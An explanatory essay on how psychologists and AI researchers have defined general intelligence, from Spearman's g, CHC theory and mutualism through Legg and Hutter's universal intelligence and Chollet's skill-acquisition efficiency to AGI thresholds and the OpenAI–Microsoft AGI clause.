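Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, divided general intelligence into fluid and crystallized ability. Fluid ability is the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as finding the next shape in a series. Crystallized ability is the knowledge and skill people build up through education and experience, such as vocabulary. The two are related, since people who reason well usually learn more from the same lessons. But fluid ability tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary holds up well into old age. A student and a retired teacher could therefore get the same total score, the student through stronger reasoning and the teacher through a larger vocabulary.

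Cattell later added more broad capacities, including memory, speed and fluency in retrieving ideas, and these took the place of a single *g* (McGrew, 2023, *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*). His student John Horn extended the list and rejected *g* outright, regarding it as a statistical abstraction that corresponded to no ability or mechanism in the brain.

### Carroll's survey and the CHC label

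The American psychologist John Carroll spent a decade reanalysing more than 460 sets of test data and published the results in 1993. His model has three levels, with narrow abilities such as spelling or visual memory at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge, visual processing and processing speed in the middle, and *g* at the top. Horn disagreed about *g* but compared the work to Mendeleev's periodic table. Carroll thought *g* might reflect something biological, but he admitted that it could be a "mathematical artifact".

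In 1999 Richard Woodcock, who co-wrote the Woodcock–Johnson ability tests, persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept "Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory" as an umbrella term, because the teams revising two major tests needed a common vocabulary. According to McGrew, who worked with both men, each was later annoyed that people took the name to mean they agreed. McGrew now recommends the plural, "CHC theories". Horn and Carroll's theories do largely agree on the broad abilities, and most major individually administered intelligence tests now follow their scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues also took the abilities they score in AI systems from it.

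Critics of CHC theory say that it explains little, makes few testable predictions and depends too heavily on the Woodcock–Johnson tests. The tests' developers used the theory to design them, then used people's scores as evidence for the theory. McGrew, one of the developers, grants that this was a fair point about the early research. He replies that a later study drew on six test batteries and more than 3,900 people, and supported the CHC classification of all but one of 66 tests.

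McGrew and Carroll also set out to test Horn's position. They analysed 46 Woodcock–Johnson tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. McGrew's final version of the analysis has a large general factor, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.86. McGrew concludes that Carroll's model describes the data better than Horn's. That may be right, but high loadings can't answer Horn's objection that *g* matched nothing in the brain.

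The same data count against the separate proposal that fluid reasoning and *g* are identical. Fluid reasoning loaded 0.83 on *g*, a little below crystallized knowledge at 0.89.

### Is it worth reporting the broad abilities?

Even psychologists who accept *g* disagree about whether to report scores for broad abilities to the people they test. Gary Canivez and colleagues argue that psychologists mostly shouldn't, because these scores are too unreliable for judging an individual and add very little information beyond the total score. Timothy Keith, Matthew Reynolds and colleagues find that some broad abilities affect reading, writing or mathematics beyond the effect of *g*.

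Keith and Reynolds usually assume that *g* affects the broad abilities, which in turn affect the tests. Canivez and colleagues instead use a "bifactor" model, in which *g* affects every test directly and the broad abilities account only for what *g* does not explain.

In the example with verbal and spatial tests, each verbal test loads 0.80 on verbal ability, which therefore accounts for 64% of the variation in its scores. Verbal and spatial ability correlate at 0.5, so if both are equally related to *g*, then *g* accounts for half of the variation in each. A bifactor model therefore splits the 64% equally, attributing 32% to *g* and 32% to verbal ability. Verbal ability looks half as important, even though the data are the same, because the model attributes to *g* everything the two have in common.

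In *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023) left *g* out of their analysis. They analysed scores from people aged 9 to 19 on the fourth edition of the Woodcock–Johnson tests. In a network analysis, each test is a point, and a line joins two tests if their scores are still related after the researchers allow for all the other tests. The tests formed clusters that matched the main CHC broad abilities, with working memory and control of attention near the centre of the network.

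This supports reporting a profile, but it isn't evidence against *g*, because a single common cause would also produce a network. For example, one general factor could have produced the table for vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and memory, yet all six pairs of tests remain correlated after controlling for the other two. The correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic falls from 0.56 to 0.40, and that between puzzles and memory falls from 0.30 to 0.10.

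### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another way for abilities to become correlated without a common cause. In their "mutualism" model, abilities start out separate and help each other develop. Reasoning well helps a child work out the meanings of new words, and knowing more words helps the child follow more complicated reasoning.

In a simple case with two abilities, each has its own limit, K, which depends on the child's genes and surroundings. Each also gets a boost from the other, of strength m. Growth stops when

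x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁.

If m is 0.2, a child whose limits are 10 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning will reach 12.5 in both. A child with the same vocabulary limit but a reasoning limit of 5 will reach about 11.5 in vocabulary and about 7.3 in reasoning, so the weaker reasoning has held back their vocabulary.

Suppose that the limits vary equally and are uncorrelated across children. The finished abilities will still correlate, at 2m/(1 + m²), or about 0.38. A factor analysis would find a general factor, although none helped to produce the scores.

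Mutualism predicts that correlations between abilities start low and strengthen as children develop, which researchers can check by testing the same children repeatedly. It also suggests that training one ability should improve others. McGrew and colleagues point out that attempts to raise *g* have mostly failed, and treat this as a problem for the view that *g* is a cause. It is also a problem for mutualism, unless training raises scores temporarily without changing the limits on ability.

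### Process overlap theory

Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published a different account, process overlap theory, in 2016. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes it as a new version of Thomson's sampling model. Thomson's bonds were all alike, but Kovacs and Conway distinguish processes that serve one kind of task, such as mentally rotating a shape, from executive processes that many tasks need, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. In their theory, tests correlate largely because they require some of the same executive processes.

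These processes can also act as a bottleneck. Suppose someone doing a sum in their head has a 90% chance of getting the arithmetic right and a 50% chance of keeping track of the steps. If success requires both, and they are independent, the chance of a correct answer is 45%. Perfect arithmetic would raise it only to 50%.

Working memory and attention were central in the network analysis, which fits this theory well. The high loading of crystallized knowledge in the 46-test study fits less well, since recalling a fact makes little use of executive processes. But that battery included many tests of school subjects, which may have made the general factor reflect knowledge more heavily.

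Under any sampling theory, tests that shared no processes would be uncorrelated. Giving people such tests would be a decisive experiment, but *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* suggests that tests of a single pure ability may be impossible to construct.

### Gardner and Sternberg

Two theories that became popular outside psychometrics give *g* a much smaller role. In 1983 Howard Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth for recognizing plants, animals and other parts of nature. He drew largely on evidence from cases such as child prodigies and people who had lost one ability through brain damage but kept the rest, rather than on test correlations.

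This evidence shows that a person can be strong in one ability and weak in another, but not that abilities are uncorrelated in most people. In 2006 Beth Visser and colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. The tests of language, logic, space, nature and understanding other people all loaded substantially on *g*. The musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests were less closely related to it, and the bodily tests mainly measured physical skill.

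Robert Sternberg divided intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts, and argued that ordinary tests measure mainly the analytical one. He designed a test of all three. Nathan Brody reanalysed the results in 2003 and concluded that the three scores were not independent of one another or of *g*. Ordinary tests plausibly neglect some practical knowledge, but Sternberg's results do not show that practical intelligence is a separate general ability.

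### *g* as a summary and *g* as a cause

*Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* reports that most researchers agree on the positive manifold and agree that it can be described by a hierarchy with *g* at the top. Even Horn, who thought the top level meant nothing, accepted that the broad abilities were correlated. Researchers still disagree about what *g* is. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and others have suggested mental speed.

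All these theories bear on the choice between the formative and reflective readings of *g*. McGrew and colleagues call the statistical summary "psychometric *g*" and the supposed cause in the brain "theoretical *g*", and complain that researchers often treat the two as the same. If *g* is only a summary, a high *g* does not cause someone to do well on tests.

More correlations of the usual kind won't decide between these accounts. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) points out that Thomson's model can match a factor model's correlations as closely as one likes. Mutualism can also produce a general factor. The correlations may even have causes unrelated to how minds work. Thomson's book describes Bronson Price's suggestion that if people choose partners for their overall merit, separate talents will tend to come together in their children.

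Arithmetic also explains part of the positive manifold. Thomson noted that if two lists each rank people in the opposite order to a third, those two must agree. The average correlation among 11 tests therefore cannot fall below −0.1, though it can be as high as 1. This explains why nobody finds a table of strong negative correlations, but not why the average in people is as high as 0.45 to 0.50.

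Deciding between the theories will take other kinds of evidence, such as how correlations change during childhood and whether an improvement in one ability spreads to others. The answer doesn't matter for many purposes, such as using a total score to predict which pupils will struggle at school. But it matters a great deal to anyone trying to make pupils more able, who would have one thing to work on if *g* is a single cause and many if one of the other theories is right.

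## How AI researchers defined general intelligence from 1950 to 2023

AI researchers have defined general intelligence by pass-or-fail tests, by single scales and by lists of abilities. For the first fifty years, they took little from the psychologists' dispute over *g*. Later definitions drew more on psychology, and two of them, from 2007 and 2019, are precise enough to write as equations.

### Turing's imitation game

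Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define "machine" or "think". He argued that if ordinary use settled what the words meant, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His earlier report, *Intelligent Machinery*, had ended with a restricted version of the game in which the players only play chess.

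Turing framed his prediction about the imitation game as a matter of degree. He expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People now usually treat the game as pass-or-fail, and a machine passes if judges can't reliably pick it out. The game has no list of abilities and doesn't draw on mental testing. It requires breadth only because the judge can bring up any subject.

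*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects the main objections to the Turing test. The test rewards resemblance to humans, so a machine that is much better than people at arithmetic has to hide it, and faking typing errors helps. A machine could also pass without intelligence, like one imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that looks up its replies in an impossibly large table. The result depends on the judges too. In one contest they mistook a person for a machine, one of them because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

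### General problem solving and generality

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that compared its current position with its goal, picked out a difference and looked for a step that would reduce it. If it couldn't yet take that step, making the step possible became a new goal. "General" meant that one procedure could handle logic, puzzles and algebra, once somebody had put each problem into a suitable form.

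Newell and Simon took a good deal from a different branch of psychology than Spearman's. They recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems and compared the recordings with their program's steps. From this they learned how a person solves a problem, whereas factor analysis describes how people differ in solving many problems.

In 1976, Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* proposed that a system has what it needs for "general intelligent action" if and only if it has the right machinery for manipulating symbols. They meant action of about the same scope as a person's. A system capable of it can behave in a way that suits its own ends and the demands of its surroundings in any real situation, "within some limits of speed and complexity". Read as a definition, this sets a threshold at human scope. But Newell and Simon were mainly making a claim about what kind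 of machine could be intelligent, so they gave no test and did not specify the limits.

John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, complained for decades that its programs lacked generality. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls him a rare advocate of generality at the time, who thought AI could achieve it through better stores of knowledge. McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" (quoted by Legg and Hutter), and added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. If intelligence varies in kind as well as degree, neither a threshold nor a single scale can describe it fully, though McCarthy did not list the kinds.

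In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of getting machines to do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Researchers could make progress under that definition one task at a time, with a new program for each, and this is largely what they did.

Some researchers tried using psychologists' tests. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY, which solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski, whom Legg and Hutter quote, later turned the idea into a definition that applies a threshold to a list of tests. Under it, a system counts as intelligent if and only if it does very well on every recognised intelligence test for people. Legg and Hutter object that a bundle of separate programs, each written for one type of question, might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. Psychologists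 assume that the test-taker is not such a bundle, which is safe for people but not for machines.

### The name "AGI" and the employment test

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper. According to Burnell and colleagues, he applied it to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of operations. This definition sets a threshold with several conditions. The complexity condition is strange because it would exclude a machine that could do everything a person can but was much simpler than a brain.

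In 2001 Shane Legg, who didn't know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel as the title of a book. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book in 2007. They described AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". These features are all matters of degree. The description doesn't mention human-level performance, which most people now consider part of the meaning of AGI.

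Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed an "employment test" in 2005. To pass, machines would have to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably, so the test is also a scale. It doesn't draw on psychology, because it measures only whether machines can do the work.

The fraction depends on whether one counts occupations or the jobs people hold. Suppose 100 people work in ten occupations, with 55 driving and five in each of the other nine. A machine that can only drive can do 10% of the occupations but 55% of the jobs, while a machine that can do everything except drive can do 90% of the occupations but 45% of the jobs. OpenAI's charter turns a similar idea, "most economically valuable work", into a threshold and has a similar problem.

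### Universal intelligence

Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program. They looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common, including Alfred Binet's "adapting oneself to circumstances", and summarized it as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of this summary mathematically.

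The agent and its environment take turns. On each turn the agent receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. Legg and Hutter took the idea of rewards partly from research on animals, since a psychologist can't explain a task to a rat but can feed it when it gets the task right. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.

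K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)). There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter couldn't give them all equal weight. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is preferable. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. The expected answer is 10 because its rule is simpler.

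This toy version has only three environments. "Repeat" rewards the agent for pressing the same button every time, "Alternate" rewards it for switching buttons, and the third is chess. The complexities are invented, and a real description of chess would be far longer than 10 bits.

| Environment | Complexity (K) | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
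| Repeat | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternate | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner's universal intelligence is 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.325, and the chess program's is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic program that remembers which actions have led to rewards. Their reason is that Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

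The result is one number, and strength in one environment can make up for weakness in another. The learner would gain as much by improving from 0.9 to 0.904 on Repeat as the chess program gets from playing perfectly. The number also does not show an agent's profile of abilities, since many combinations of strengths could produce 0.325.

The equation doesn't mark a point at which an agent becomes generally intelligent. The scale runs from agents that do badly in almost every environment to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score but couldn't run on any computer. People are somewhere in between, and Legg and Hutter don't know where. They suspect that humans might do worse than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

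### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine". Suppose another machine has chess built in, so that chess takes one bit to describe, Repeat takes 10 and Alternate takes 11. The agents haven't changed, but the chess program now scores 0.5 and the learner about 0.001.

Switching machines changes the complexity of anything by no more than a fixed number of bits, which is nine in this example. Mathematicians often ignore the choice of machine for this reason, and nine bits would hardly matter for a program a million bits long. But the weights are powers of two, so a nine-bit change can multiply an environment's weight by 512.

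Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could reorder agents, but expected the effect to be small between simple machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect could be very large. They imagined an environment in which the agent's first action leads permanently either to "heaven", with the maximum reward, or to "hell", with no reward. They gave this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so any agent whose first action leads to heaven scores above 0.999, and any agent whose first action leads to hell scores below 0.001. A single arbitrary choice thus produces what looks like a threshold between agents.

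The same trick works against any agent that always makes a definite first move. For AIXI, one can find its first action and build an environment that punishes that action, which puts AIXI near the bottom of the scale. Leike and Hutter also show that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine puts it near the top. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective unless someone can say which machines are natural, and previous attempts to do so had failed.

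The proof shows that the measure is not the absolute scale Legg and Hutter hoped for, because they have to decide which problems count most, as the makers of an IQ test do. It doesn't show that the measure would give silly results on an ordinary programming language, since nobody would choose these rigged machines in practice.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for how they are weighted. The weights then need some other justification, such as how often an agent will actually meet each environment.

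Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a test. José Hernández-Orallo had already produced a related test that could be run, the C-test, which uses a computable kind of complexity and asks only for the missing item in a series. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between one series going forwards and another going backwards. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that such puzzles don't require the agent to act on anything.

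### A list of competencies

In 2012 *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, by Sam Adams, Goertzel and colleagues, took a less mathematical approach. It listed areas of competence that a human-level system would need, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning, planning, communication, social interaction, motivation and emotion. Hardly any AI benchmark covers the last two. The paper drew on developmental psychology and proposed settings, such as a preschool, in which a system could show many competencies together.

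This list of abilities resembles the profiles that Burnell and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues later proposed. Adams and colleagues gave no common scale for the areas and no rule for combining them, so two people could use the list to describe the same system and still disagree about whether it had reached human level.

### Chollet's efficiency of learning

Chollet agrees with Legg and Hutter that intelligence is a matter of degree, but thinks they were wrong to leave humans out of the definition. Under a mathematical result called the "no free lunch" theorem, any two algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems. Legg and Hutter avoid this result by giving simple environments more weight. Chollet concludes that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense, so researchers have to state a measure's scope, the range of tasks it covers.

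In Chollet's view, human *g* doesn't count against this. People's scores on a battery of sports tests would probably all correlate, yielding a general factor of physical fitness, but a very fit person would still be helpless on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one.

The definition itself is that intelligence is a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of priors, experience and generalization difficulty. In symbols,

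"On the Measure of Intelligence" (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a set of tasks. Its formula is I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]. For each task, θ is the required level of skill and ω is the value placed on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system up to that level, weighted by the probability of that course, p(C). GD is how much the task requires the system to generalize beyond its training, P is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and E is the relevant experience it gains during training. A system therefore scores higher when it reaches the required skill with less prior knowledge and experience, or on tasks that require more generalization.

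The required skill is θ, and ω is the value somebody places on reaching it. Each course of training has a probability, p(C), so a system that learns a task only some of the time gets a lower score. The other three terms are easiest to understand by imagining the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

- P, the system's priors, is the share of that program already present in the system before training.
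- E, its experience, is the share that training supplies. Information counts only if it is relevant and new to the system, but a slow learner that needs to see it again is charged for it again.
- GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share that the system still lacks when one puts together what it started with and the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with a small example. A system learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but that rule fails if the next point is −0.1 and the answer is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the answer of the nearer one would succeed. On Legg and Hutter's measure, agents score higher on average if they prefer the simplest explanation of the past, while on Chollet's they earn credit for coping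 when that explanation turns out to be inadequate.

Now take three invented systems that all reach the same skill on one task, with ω, θ and the probability of their training all set to 1:

| | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Well-prepared system | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

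A user would see no difference between the three systems, since they perform the task equally well. The quick learner scores twice as high as the slow one because it needed less training, and nine times as high as the system that began with most of the answer. A system that started with the whole answer would score zero because it would have nothing left to generalize.

### Why skill on known tasks is no evidence

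That zero follows from Chollet's main argument. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing how to play. The inference fails for machines because developers can give them skill in two other ways. They can write their own knowledge into the program, in which case the intelligence is theirs. Or they can supply so much training data that every situation the system will face resembles one in the data.

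Chollet describes a hypothetical program that stores past situations with good responses to them and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With enough data, it could master any video game even if it could barely generalize. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

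Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem if developers know what the tasks are. Chollet therefore wants tests whose tasks are new to both the system and its developers. ARC was the first attempt. Its puzzles have about three worked examples on average, and Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private.

ARC draws heavily on psychology. It resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test from the 1930s, and is meant to test fluid rather than crystallized ability. To keep the comparison with people fair, its tasks require only kinds of knowledge that some developmental psychologists think infants are born with, such as that objects persist, simple counting and basic geometry. Chollet also matches his levels of generalization to the layers of CHC theory, with *g* at the top, but advises AI researchers not to use the psychologists' list of broad abilities as a template.

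Chollet writes that general intelligence "is not a binary property". His definition sets a threshold of skill for each task, but no overall score at which a system becomes an AGI. Human performance is a reference point, and Chollet expects that a system could eventually match or exceed people's scope and efficiency.

The argument about what a high score can prove is convincing, but skill still matters. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system wants the one that makes the fewest mistakes, even if it learned from a million cases and a rival learned from a thousand. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) praises Chollet's definition but questions whether the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, since it also seems to include knowing a lot and using that knowledge well.

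Chollet's equation can't be computed exactly, because it uses the same kind of shortest-program length as Legg and Hutter's. Someone also has to choose the scope and the value of each task. ARC scores are therefore only indirect evidence about the quantity Chollet defined. Aguilera Briones suggests that ARC may instead measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses a simpler stand-in. It puts systems into unfamiliar game-like environments and compares how many actions they and people need to solve them. GPT-6 Astra has scored close to the maximum in one set-up, but the organisation that runs the test had warned against treating such a result as proof of AGI, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

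### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 experts, most of them psychologists, which Legg and Hutter had also quoted in 2007. The statement defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. This definition treats intelligence as a single capability, much like *g*, and describes it by listing things it enables people to do.

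Bubeck and colleagues tested GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and understanding other people's beliefs. Because it might have memorised the answers to standard tests, they also made up tasks it was unlikely to have seen. One task was to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams. They then deleted the code for the horn, and GPT-4 put a horn back in the right place. They concluded that one could reasonably regard GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of an AGI.

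Critics pointed out that much of the evidence consisted of examples the researchers had chosen themselves, rather than scores on a fixed set of tasks with a human baseline. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was informal. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because that version of GPT-4 was not public. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, which is a serious gap by Chollet's standard. An unusual task such as the unicorn is better evidence than a law exam, but without the data nobody could say how unusual it was for GPT-4. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI.

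Some critics objected to the 1994 statement itself, which appeared during the controversy over the book *The Bell Curve* and included claims about racial differences in average IQ. Their objection is a reason to choose another source, but it doesn't show that the list of abilities is wrong.

Bubeck and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was poor at tasks that required planning ahead, and that it could not go on learning from experience after its training. Both abilities are in the 1994 definition they had adopted. Whether GPT-4 was "incomplete" AGI or not AGI at all depends on whether a system needs every ability on the list, which the definition leaves open. Psychologists had written it to describe people, all of whom can plan and learn from experience to some extent, so they had no reason to decide how to classify a system that could pass a law exam but could not learn from experience.

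## AGI as a threshold

People have proposed at least four kinds of threshold for AGI: matching humans at every cognitive task, outperforming them at most paid work, earning a set sum of money, and passing a fixed list of tests. A system could meet one without meeting the others. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote the paid-work threshold into a contract in 2019 and kept an AGI clause for almost seven years, so their agreement is the best evidence of how such a threshold works in practice.

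### Four kinds of threshold

The most demanding kind of threshold requires a system to match people at every cognitive task. Checking this would mean giving the same tasks to the system and to people, and finding none on which the system did worse. Nobody can test every task, and success on a sample doesn't prove success on the rest. If a system passes 300 tasks drawn at random, we can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than one in a hundred tasks of that sort, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. Even a failure rate below 1% could mean a great many failed tasks.

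A threshold definition also has to specify which humans the system must match. If it must equal the best person at each task, no human would pass, since the best chess player isn't also the best tax lawyer. If it only has to equal the average person, it could qualify without being able to do any skilled job. But an average person can learn a skilled job, so the definition also has to specify whether the system gets time to learn.

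Small changes in definition can move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116, 69 years later. Many forecasters now expect much earlier dates.

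OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, sets the threshold at most economically valuable work rather than every cognitive task. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, points out that the charter's definition requires wide coverage of jobs, better results than people get, and a high degree of autonomy, but not consciousness, emotion or humanlike thinking. To apply the definition, someone would have to list the kinds of work people do, estimate the economic value of each, and compare the system with people at each.

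Nilsson's employment test raised the problem of whether to count occupations or jobs. The charter's definition adds another problem, because the value of work depends on its price. Suppose office work accounts for $60 of every $100 of work in an economy, and physical work for the other $40. A system that outperforms people at all the office work and none of the physical work meets the threshold. If competition between AI companies then cuts the price of office work by 90%, that work is worth $6 out of a new total of $46, or 13%. The same system no longer qualifies, unless the definition uses prices from before AI became cheap.

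The charter also leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use AI tools, and how reliable the system has to be. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Whether such a system outperforms humans depends on how often humans make mistakes and who has to fix the mistakes.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 news report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before on a financial threshold for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Accountants can measure profits, but this condition was about the *ability* to generate them, so somebody would still have had to forecast what the systems could earn.

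Profit is also a poor measure of generality. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, such as a system for placing advertisements, while another gave away a system that could do almost anything. The $100 billion figure came from what OpenAI owed its investors. California Insider describes a January 2023 Microsoft memo that set Microsoft's target return at $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, with an extra 20% a year from 2025. If the AGI condition followed that entitlement, the threshold would have risen every year for reasons unrelated to AI.

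Forecasters often use a list of tests as the threshold for AGI, so that someone can judge whether a prediction came true. For one question on the forecasting website Metaculus, users predict when an AI system will pass a version of the Turing test, score 90% on a set of language puzzles, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The system must have seen fewer than ten old SAT papers in training.

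This list is far more exact than the charter. But it includes no reason why passing those four tests would amount to general intelligence, and a developer who knew the list could prepare a system for it. Outsiders also can't check whether a system stayed within the limit on SAT papers if the company keeps its training data secret. Thresholds that are easiest to check tend to be furthest from what people mean by AGI.

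### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its computing costs. Their contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter's wording is nearly the same, but it refers to "systems" rather than "a system". The contract therefore seems to require one system that can do most of this work by itself, whereas many specialised programs might together satisfy the charter.

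Under a clause in its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. 虎嗅's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) explains the clause as a way to protect OpenAI's mission by letting investors profit only until AGI arrived, after which AGI would be too important to belong to one company. That purpose is sensible, but the clause left the decision to OpenAI, which stood to gain from it.

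The $100 billion condition came with the 2023 agreement. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to the work-based definition, so a system would have had to meet both. The two companies did not publish this condition, and the figure comes from documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would no longer have the final say on whether it had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Microsoft's exclusive rights also lasted only until AGI. But Microsoft would have kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

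Microsoft gave up some of its control over OpenAI's cloud business in the same deal. The analyst Zeus Kerravala told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had in effect traded that control for "technological certainty and long-term IP access". The panel made the decision more independent, but the announcement included neither a definition of AGI nor the names of any experts.

By then, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI seemed to think of AGI as a single event. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder. OpenAI had written in March 2025 that it no longer expected AGI to arrive suddenly and now viewed the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

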